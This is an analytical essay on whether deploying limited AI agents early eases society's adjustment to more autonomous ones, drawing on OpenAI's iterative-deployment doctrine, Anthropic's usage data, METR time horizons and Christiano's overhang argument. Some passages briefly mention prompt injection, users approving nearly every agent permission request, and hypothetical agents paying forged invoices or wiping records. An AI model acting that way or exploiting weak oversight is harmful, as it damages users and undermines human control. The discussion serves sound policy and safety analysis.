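# Whether early deployment of trusted weak AI agents reduces a later jump in autonomy

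## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

AI agents are AI systems that can take actions for their users, such as running code, browsing the web and sending messages, as well as answer questions. Researchers and AI companies disagree about whether wide use of today's limited agents will make it safer to introduce much more powerful ones. Supporters of early deployment think it lets society get used to machine autonomy in small steps, so a stronger agent will be less of a shock. Opponents think it makes people dependent on agents and speeds up the development of stronger ones.

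Two hypothetical societies get the same powerful agent on the same day. In the first, people have used limited agents for three years. After one agent paid a forged invoice, banks began holding any payment that an agent starts until a person confirms it. After another wiped a company's records, insurers began asking about backups. Courts have ruled on who pays for such mistakes. In the second society, agents have stayed in laboratories, and no member of the public has given one a password. When the powerful agent arrives, the first society already has some rules and habits that the second has to invent while the agent is at work.

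This comparison favours early deployment partly because it assumes the powerful agent arrives on the same date either way. But three years of selling weak agents may have funded the research that produced the powerful one. In that case, the society with experience of weak agents gets the powerful agent sooner, and agents are already doing far more of its work. Much of the dispute is about whether it is reasonable to assume the same date.

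### Agents, autonomy and two kinds of trust

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a practical one, under which an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make.

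Their five levels correspond to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their example, they keep the model, its tools and the request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and vary only the role. An operator plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits a shared plan with the agent and splits the tasks. A consultant gives preferences and feedback to an agent that plans and carries out the work, and may have no way to take over directly. Approvers and observers do even less. A simple agent can therefore have much more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each action.

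Autonomy can therefore rise without any new model if someone loosens the permissions. The gap between the autonomy that existing models could exercise and the autonomy that society has experience with is the *autonomy overhang*. The fear is that this gap could close suddenly, for instance if competition pushed many firms to drop human approval in the same few months. Anthropic uses the narrower term *deployment overhang* for the part it has tried to measure, the difference between the autonomy its models can handle and what they exercise in practice. Public understanding can lag as well. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. A month later, in *Ten years*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had an AI that beat most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions.

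A *trusted weak agent* is one that is reliable enough for people to delegate to and too limited to cause a catastrophe by itself. People may trust an agent because it is too weak to do much damage, or because they believe its aims are good and expect it to behave well even where it could do great harm. Testing what an agent can do provides evidence of weakness, but evidence of good aims is much harder to collect because it has to come from how the agent behaves when it has real opportunities to misbehave. Trust based on weakness is no longer justified once the agent becomes capable enough to do serious harm, so it would be a mistake for a society that has spent three years with harmless agents to carry that confidence over to their successors.

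Some current systems are already too capable to be trusted on the grounds that they are weak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates the company's Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's case for releasing it therefore has to rest on safeguards, alignment and monitoring. Restrictions can partly substitute for weakness. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users decide what the agents may do on their own, and the actions the agents propose go through a separate check. Permissions limit what such an agent can do, but they are easy to change.

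### Two causal chains

The case for early deployment is a causal chain. People use limited agents (exposure), and some of those agents fail in public (incidents). Engineers, users and officials work out why they failed (lessons) and then change software, laws and habits (adaptation). When a stronger agent arrives, the jump is smaller, meaning there is less of a gap between what society knows and what it faces.

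The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the engineering version of this argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company SSI, in an interview in November 2025. Patel could think of no other engineering discipline that made its products safe mostly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever said that reading an essay about what AI will do cannot compare with watching an AI do it, and he thought that even most people who work on AI cannot picture the systems to come.

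Each step in the argument can fail. Victims may keep an incident quiet. Engineers may learn a lesson that never reaches legislators, or the lesson may apply to weak agents but not to strong ones. The argument also needs agents that are reliable enough for people to adopt but unreliable enough that people learn from their failures instead of only becoming familiar with them. Its supporters seldom discuss this tension.

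The case against early deployment also starts with the weak agents succeeding. As people come to trust agents, they hand over more work and let the older ways of doing it lapse. At some point they reach *dependence*, where withdrawing the agents would be too disruptive to be practical. Widespread use also brings developers revenue and attracts competitors. Both speed up progress, which leaves everyone less time to prepare for the dangerous systems.

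The usual example of the commercial part is ChatGPT. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a large increase in the use of language models and spending on them. In his account, it also brought OpenAI capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. He expects competition to reduce human control too, because firms will remove the person from the loop once that person adds nothing to the result. Dependence and acceleration are separate harms, though. A society could come to depend on agents without powerful AI arriving any sooner, and a product that people could easily give up could still start a race between AI companies.

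Both chains may be true at once, so the net effect depends on their relative size. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful agents would arrive in six years without early deployment, and that society would make one unit of preparation a year until then, for a total of six. Suppose also that early deployment brings their arrival forward to four years from now. Society would then be better prepared, with eight units, if exposure doubled the pace of preparation, but worse prepared, with five, if exposure raised the pace by only a quarter. This calculation leaves out dependence, which can take away the option of switching agents off however much people have learned.

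### Earlier than when, and by whom?

Whether a deployment counts as early depends on the alternative. A company with a working agent could sell it now, sell it a year later after more testing, or give it first to a small group of screened users. The plan furthest from early deployment is what Patel and Sutskever called a "straight shot", in which a company releases no products on the way to superintelligence. Sutskever saw merit in it because a company outside the market avoids competition and the hard trade-offs that come with it. But he also saw value in letting the world see powerful AI, and over the previous year he had come to give more weight to deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, which leaves open what to release first. Since even this plan includes some early deployment, the disagreement narrows to how weak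 the first public system should be.

Who holds back matters just as much. If one company waits while its competitors sell, the public gets almost the same exposure and the race continues almost unchanged, so neither chain implies much difference. If all the leading developers wait, by agreement or by law, both chains apply in full. People debating the claim often switch between these two cases without saying so. A company can fairly defend its own launch by pointing out that others would have launched anyway, but that doesn't justify the industry as a whole launching.

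A developer can also use a model inside the company, often before the public can, which is called *internal deployment*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research and external release. An agent that stays inside the company gives the public no experience, but it can still help the company's researchers build the next model. The case for early release looks considerably stronger if the realistic alternative is internal deployment than if the alternative is that nobody uses the agent.

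Releases also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Mowshowitz separates closed deployment, where the company runs the model and can switch it off, from open deployment, where it publishes the model for others to run. Developers can be much more aggressive with closed deployment, because they have better options when something goes wrong.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

The case for early deployment rests on the doctrine of *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases a series of gradually stronger systems and learns from each before releasing the next. OpenAI has argued for it more than anyone, and its practice goes back to GPT-2, announced in February 2019. GPT-2 continued a text by predicting the next word, and could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI published a much smaller version and kept back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that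 training adjusts). It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. In May it called this procedure staged release. It would publish larger versions one after another, so that people had time to assess each one and discuss what it meant for society.

The staged release of GPT-2 did produce evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which accompanied a 774-million-parameter version in August, reported work by Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI also found that software for detecting machine-written text was accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percentage terms, while practical use would probably require at least 99.9%. The company planned to publish the full model within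 months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change the plan. It published the full model in November. By then others had released larger models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company had kept to its stages to give the field a test case of the whole process. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of staged release as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

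GPT-2 has two weaknesses as a precedent for agents. It took no actions, so nobody learned anything about autonomy from it. OpenAI also did not control the timing, since by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, gives the fullest statement of the doctrine. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy less powerful versions first, to avoid a situation with only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation, and lets them decide what they want while the stakes are fairly low. The company also saw reason to distrust purely theoretical planning, because most expert predictions about the field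 had been wrong.

OpenAI also wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It warned that deployment might empower malicious actors, disrupt society and the economy, or accelerate "an unsafe race". The last of these harms is the core of the case against early deployment. OpenAI did not explain how to tell when the balance had shifted.

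OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied the doctrine to a view about how AI progresses. In a discontinuous world, AGI arrives in a single leap from systems that solve toy problems, and developers can only rehearse for that moment by treating today's models with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. In a continuous world, AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, under which it concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It cautioned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that if the risks grew too large, it might limit a model to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

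Even if the premise is true, it doesn't sufficiently support the conclusion. Mowshowitz disputed the premise, listing GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that had felt like jumps. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. Mowshowitz's better argument was that ChatGPT's effect on spending had little to do with whether progress is continuous. Continuous progress helps lessons carry over from one model to the next, but it does nothing to stop a race.

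Smooth progress in what models can do does not guarantee smooth progress in what people let them do, either. A company could release a slightly better model every three months while its customers approved every action by hand, and the autonomy overhang would grow with each release. This is where the claim about trusted weak agents goes further than OpenAI's doctrine, since it requires the public to meet autonomy in small steps, as well as capability. (Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, has made a different overhang argument, about whether improving agents now leaves less room for sudden progress later.)

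### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, praised most of the 2025 text but accused the company of rewriting history. OpenAI had used GPT-2 as its example of the caution that goes with viewing AGI as discontinuous. In posts that Nolan quotes, Brundage replied that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for this caution. He added that none of this was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

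The documents support Brundage's account of the history. In its 2019 posts, OpenAI gave misuse as the reason for holding GPT-2 back and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. The company seems to have noticed part of the problem. Mowshowitz quoted a version of the 2025 text that read "didn't release the model", and the current version reads "initially didn't release". Altman's later account is also closer to Brundage's. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment.

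The objection is mostly about the burden of proof. Brundage thought that the text made concerns look alarmist, so that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on them and would otherwise "just keep shipping". OpenAI followed a different rule in August 2019, when it treated the next release as provisional and let its partners' findings count against it. Both rules are forms of iterative deployment, but the 2019 rule requires the developer to learn enough to justify the next step, while the one Brundage feared requires critics to learn enough to prevent it. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not settle which rule is better. Mowshowitz argues that staged release is meant to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still stop, and that iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

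Other critics objected to the experiment itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". This objection also applies to staged release, because some people have to be in the first stage.

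### From chatbots to agents

OpenAI applied the doctrine to agents when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, Altman advised users to give the agent only the minimum access it needed, and defended the launch by saying it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality". OpenAI was therefore describing a weak agent that people should not yet trust very far. The launch fits iterative deployment well but fits the claim about trusted weak agents less well, because users who follow Altman's advice get little experience of real delegation, and the incidents come from users who ignore it.

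By April 2026 Altman was describing the strategy as a need for society to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", and he promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence came in. As stated, that policy returns the burden of proof to roughly where it stood in 2019. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as human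 capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI, but it no longer relies on its own release schedule to keep the steps small, and it is asking its rivals to accept the same limits.

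## How far does the use of agents lag behind what they can do?

Whether society is meeting autonomy in small steps depends on how far its experience with agents lags behind what the agents already on sale can do. The most detailed evidence, from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, suggests that people let agents do less on their own than the agents could manage. How much less is hard to say, because researchers measure use and ability in different units. Developers also have models that the public cannot use yet, and wider use of weak agents does little to close the gap between those models and the public ones.

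### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic used two sets of records for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command, and Anthropic could see each one only in isolation. The other was about 500,000 interactive sessions in Claude Code, which it could follow from start to finish. A Claude model classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

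The researchers timed turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the median turn barely changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Supervision also varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic attributes both changes to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the figures cover only accounts opened after 19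 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was probably an unusual user from the start. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stressed that these users do not intervene much more often, and about nine in ten of their turns pass without an interruption.

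Anthropic infers a deployment overhang from two trends. Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly, even as new models came out. If their length depended only on ability, each new model should have produced a jump, so the company suspects that users gradually trusted the agent with more ambitious work that existing models could already do. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

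Neither trend establishes much by itself. The smooth curve could also come from real gains in ability that spread slowly, because users do not all discover on launch day what a new model can do. The internal figures fit that reading too, since if success doubled because the models got better, employees had good reason to intervene more often in August. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Turn length is therefore only a rough guide to how much autonomy people have got used to, since it may also vary with the season and the mix of customers.

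Some autonomy goes unused because the agent stops to check with the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A developer could train the next model to ask less often, which would raise its autonomy even if users did not trust it more.

The approvals may also give people less control than they appear to. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's security newsletter *The human in the loop illusion*. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may also have stopped reading them. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that approval fatigue is real. He thinks Claude Code's "auto mode" is a better solution than constant approval requests, though he still worries about prompt injection,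 in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. A setting like this could quickly close part of the autonomy overhang because it loosens permissions for many agents at once.

Later data point the same way, though they don't update the figures on turn length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each prompt led to about 10 actions. The figure was about 12 for experts in the subject of the task and about five for novices, so knowing the subject seems to go with delegating more. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell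 from 33% to 19%, while deploying and running software, analysing data and writing documents took up a larger share. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Such use makes up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and is probably where agents have the most autonomy.

There is much less agent use to measure outside programming. In the February sample, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field had more than a few percent. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but this is an upper estimate because the model used to classify them sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, whereas checking its legal or medical work can take as much expertise as doing it.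 The habits programmers have developed may therefore transfer poorly to the people who start using agents next.

### Why turn length and time horizon do not compare

Anthropic compared its longest turns with a result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn then lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. As Anthropic says, the two numbers measure different things, so this ratio doesn't show how much of the available autonomy people were using.

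METR's number is a *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. They run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can manage, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

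A turn, by contrast, is measured in elapsed time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, almost exactly as long as the longest turns in Claude Code. If agents were that fast, the most ambitious users would have been using the model's full capability. The median turn of 45 seconds does not establish a lag either, since people often have small jobs to do. A faster model would also shorten turns while doing the same work with the same independence.

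METR's estimates of the best horizon have grown quickly, from about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart, and it regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It has since added harder tasks. Using these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

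### Turning a delay into a gap

The doubling time shows how large a gap a delay in use would create. Suppose the horizon of the best public model doubles every *T* months, and people give agents only the work that the best public model could have done *L* months ago. The horizon has doubled *L/T* times since then, so it is now 2^(*L/T*) times as long as the one people are used to. With *T* at 3.6 months, it is about 3 times as long for a lag of six months and about 10 times as long for a lag of 12 months. People a year behind a 27-hour model would be used to agents that handle tasks of just under three hours.

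This is an illustration. Nobody has measured *L*, and the six and 12 months are just round numbers. What the formula does show is how much depends on the pace of progress. From 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. If *T* was about seven months, a year's lag meant a gap of about 3 times. The same lag now means 10 times, although people are adapting no more slowly than before. (Whether deployment itself makes *T* shorter is a separate question, which belongs with the effects of deployment on AI development.)

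Errors in METR's data affect the formula fairly little, because it uses the doubling time and not the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, accounts for uncertainty in METR's human completion times. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the gap after a year between 8 and 13 times. The actual figures give a smaller ratio, though. The best measured public model of late 2025 had a horizon of nearly five hours, so 27 hours a year later is an increase of between five and six times. METR changed its tasks in between, so this is a loose check, but it is a reason not to rely on the tenfold estimate.

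A tenfold difference in time horizon does not always represent the same difference in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular above 30 minutes, so the problem affects comparisons of today's gap with those of several years ago more than comparisons of gaps among current models.

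### How much of the gap is real?

The larger doubt is whether agents perform as well on ordinary work as in METR's tests. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents' results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. It also suggests reading the human completion times as those of a new hire or contractor without the background of regular staff.

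Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models, METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. One of his sources, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That rate would put the 50% horizon on such work at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

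Naam's ratios depend on converting a general index of AI ability to METR's scale, and he answered critics who thought some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate, so the uncertainty about what agents can do on real work is larger than the gap that a year's lag would produce.

Tests scored by judgment rather than automatically also give reason for caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it sets for its employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Checking an agent closely on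 this sort of work is a sensible response to its limits and should not be counted as unused autonomy.

By contrast, the business professor Ethan Mollick thinks that people are barely using what existing models can do. In *The Overhang* (2026) he describes asking GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. The model opened Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that he had not known it could operate, built an animated scene, and worked out how to make the voices, music and sound effects. He had a film 45 minutes later. Mollick still chose the project, rejected one of the jokes and asked for further versions. He was held back by not knowing what the agent could do, which has little to do with trust. Changing an agent's permissions would not narrow a gap of this kind, but a few widely copied demonstrations might close much of it in weeks.

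On balance, this evidence suggests that a gap exists and is clearest in software, where results are easy to check. On less orderly work, the gap may be a small fraction of what the time horizons suggest. Some scepticism about the most heavily promoted claims is also reasonable. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote much the same message as Anthropic, and all three companies earn more when customers delegate more.

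### How many people have used an agent?

Until autumn 2026 most people knew about agents only second-hand, but consumer products have begun to change that. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly 3% of the population, had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September for its more expensive subscriptions, and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), the agents browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect.

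Having an account is weak evidence that someone delegates tasks to an agent. Neither company's figures separate people who only ask for a restaurant recommendation, and so learn almost nothing about autonomy, from people who learn something by letting an agent like Muse book and pay. The early-deployment argument depends on the people who delegate, and it is stronger if a fair number of them have had bookings go wrong.

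Surveys of work have the same limitation, because they mostly ask about AI in general. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. These figures are upper limits on the use of agents, since only some people who use AI use agents. Fewer than one employee in six can be using an agent at work daily, and such use is probably most common among the programmers who already dominate Anthropic's records.

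### The models the public cannot use

The comparisons so far are between public models and how people use them, but the strongest models are usually not public. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model's release, so the 27-hour figure may understate what the leading developers' unreleased models can do.

Developers seldom say how long they keep a model before releasing it, and past cases vary. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months after announcing it. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. At the current doubling time, a seven-month delay would mean a nearly fourfold gap.

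The most recent evidence is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of unnamed internal models alongside public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter used that chart to identify two internal models that have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by 1.6 or 1.7 points on a capability index. At the trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. The commenter guesses that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the comparison measures how much the versions differ, but not how long Anthropic had either of them before release. It also leaves out any internal model that has no public counterpart, which is the case that matters most.

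Outsiders can't do much better. METR had unusually deep access for this assessment and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated reason of withholding information that could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, particularly to anyone worried about a race, but it means the public has the least information about the models most likely to surprise it.

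Wider use of public agents can do little to close the gap between the best public model and the developer's own. The two delays add up, so the two gaps multiply. If everyday use trails the best public model by 12 months, and that model trails the developer's own by three, the total lag is 15 months and the total gap is a factor of about 18. If the public then gave every available agent all the autonomy it could handle, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 1.8. Further use of public agents would not reduce the remaining gap, because it depends on when the developer releases its model.

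Delaying a model's release can make the public look better adapted than it is. If a developer holds a model back for three months, users have that much longer to catch up with the best public model. Anthropic's measure of deployment overhang would tend to fall, because it compares use with models that customers already have, but the gap between everyday experience and the strongest existing model would stay the same.

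Only the developer's staff get experience with an internal model, and they may be the first to see it fail. Everyone else learns from that experience only if the company chooses to describe it. When the model is released, the public gets three months of progress in one day. Even people who have used weaker agents every day until then have had no practice with the new one.

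## Does improving agents now slow progress later?

How far everyday use trails the best agents depends on how quickly those agents improve. In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that improving agents now might slow progress later, when AI is dangerous and extra time is most useful. The best-known agents at the time were experiments such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompted a language model to plan and carry out a goal.

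### Taking the easy gains early

Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano asked what would happen if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, even though good agent design could make the models much more capable. Cheap improvements would go unused, like "dry tinder". Once agents looked profitable, investment would rise sharply and developers would make all of those improvements within a short time. If developers made some of them early, fewer would remain, and progress in that later period would be slower.

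He thought this applied to some extent to most AI investment in 2023. If AI companies bought all the available chips, they could train bigger models within a year. The next increase would have to wait until chipmakers made more chips, and the one after that until they built new factories.

Christiano was defending the publication of test results and other information about what agents can do, which is narrower than arguing for selling agents early. He argued that it would be tolerable if this also helped people build better agents. He tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, but he said he would hesitate to speed agents up deliberately for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged others from trying, because companies would look for the same improvements anyway. He added that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the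 most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4. That approach is very different from releasing a stronger model every few months.

### The clawback arithmetic

Christiano quantified this tradeoff. If better agents speed up AI progress by one day, we lose one day of preparation now. Slower progress later gives back some fraction of that day, called the *clawback* (*c*). If each later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net effect, measured in days of preparation now, is *cv* − 1.

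He guessed 0.5 for *c* and 2 for *v*, which gives a result of zero. He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, and with *v* still at 2, the result ranges from −1 to +0.8. So his estimates do not settle whether faster agent progress helps or harms.

The clawback depends mainly on how neglected a kind of work is. Christiano pointed out that it must average zero across all the inputs to AI, because moving every input forward by a day would bring powerful AI exactly a day sooner, with no time regained later. Neglected work has a positive clawback because it can easily expand later. Heavily funded work tends to have a negative one, meaning that a day's speed-up brings powerful AI forward by more than a day. Christiano thought the clawback was positive for software and well below zero for computing hardware. Others expect momentum to make it negative more generally, because early success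 attracts money and talent that speed up later progress. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite.

The value of a later day depends on what people can do with it. Christiano expected safety researchers to achieve at least twice as much once they could study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. He expected a larger increase for policy work, because governments respond to what AI can visibly do. He thought a day of policy work in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected its value to double several more times. If *v* were 4, a clawback of 0.25 would break even.

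But *v* compares later days with present ones, so it falls as the dangerous period gets closer. If that period has already begun, *v* is about 1 and the net effect is *c* − 1, which is negative for every value of *c* in Christiano's range. In 2023, Christiano estimated that faster AI progress in general had stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down at perhaps one in three. On that estimate, there is little reason to give up days now in the hope of better ones later.

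Selling agents also comes out worse under the formula than improving them, because revenue from agents pays for larger models and more chips as well as better agent design. Suppose half of the extra progress comes from agent design, with a clawback of 0.5, and half from general progress, with a clawback of zero. The combined clawback is then 0.25, and with *v* at 2 the net effect is −0.5. These shares are invented, but any agent revenue spent on hardware makes the result less favourable.

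### Was there anything to store up?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, had disputed an earlier version of the argument. It argued that closing an overhang and discovering a new capability are the same activity, so both bring dangerous systems closer. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for years before the big laboratories adopted it, and this delay slowed progress drastically.

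Christiano answered that people had found the trick several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. It became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, so almost no time was lost. This is plausible, but it also weakens his overhang argument. If an idea has to wait for a model that can use it, working on it early does little to speed up progress now or slow it later. AutoGPT is probably an example, since its design attracted a great deal of attention before the models it used could carry out long tasks.

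In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post on the training method he is known for, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one estimate treated ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The reply was that ChatGPT had such an effect because people badly underestimated language models, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 followed less than four months after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT brought the surprise forward by a few months and the acceleration did little harm.

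### How developers came to train agents

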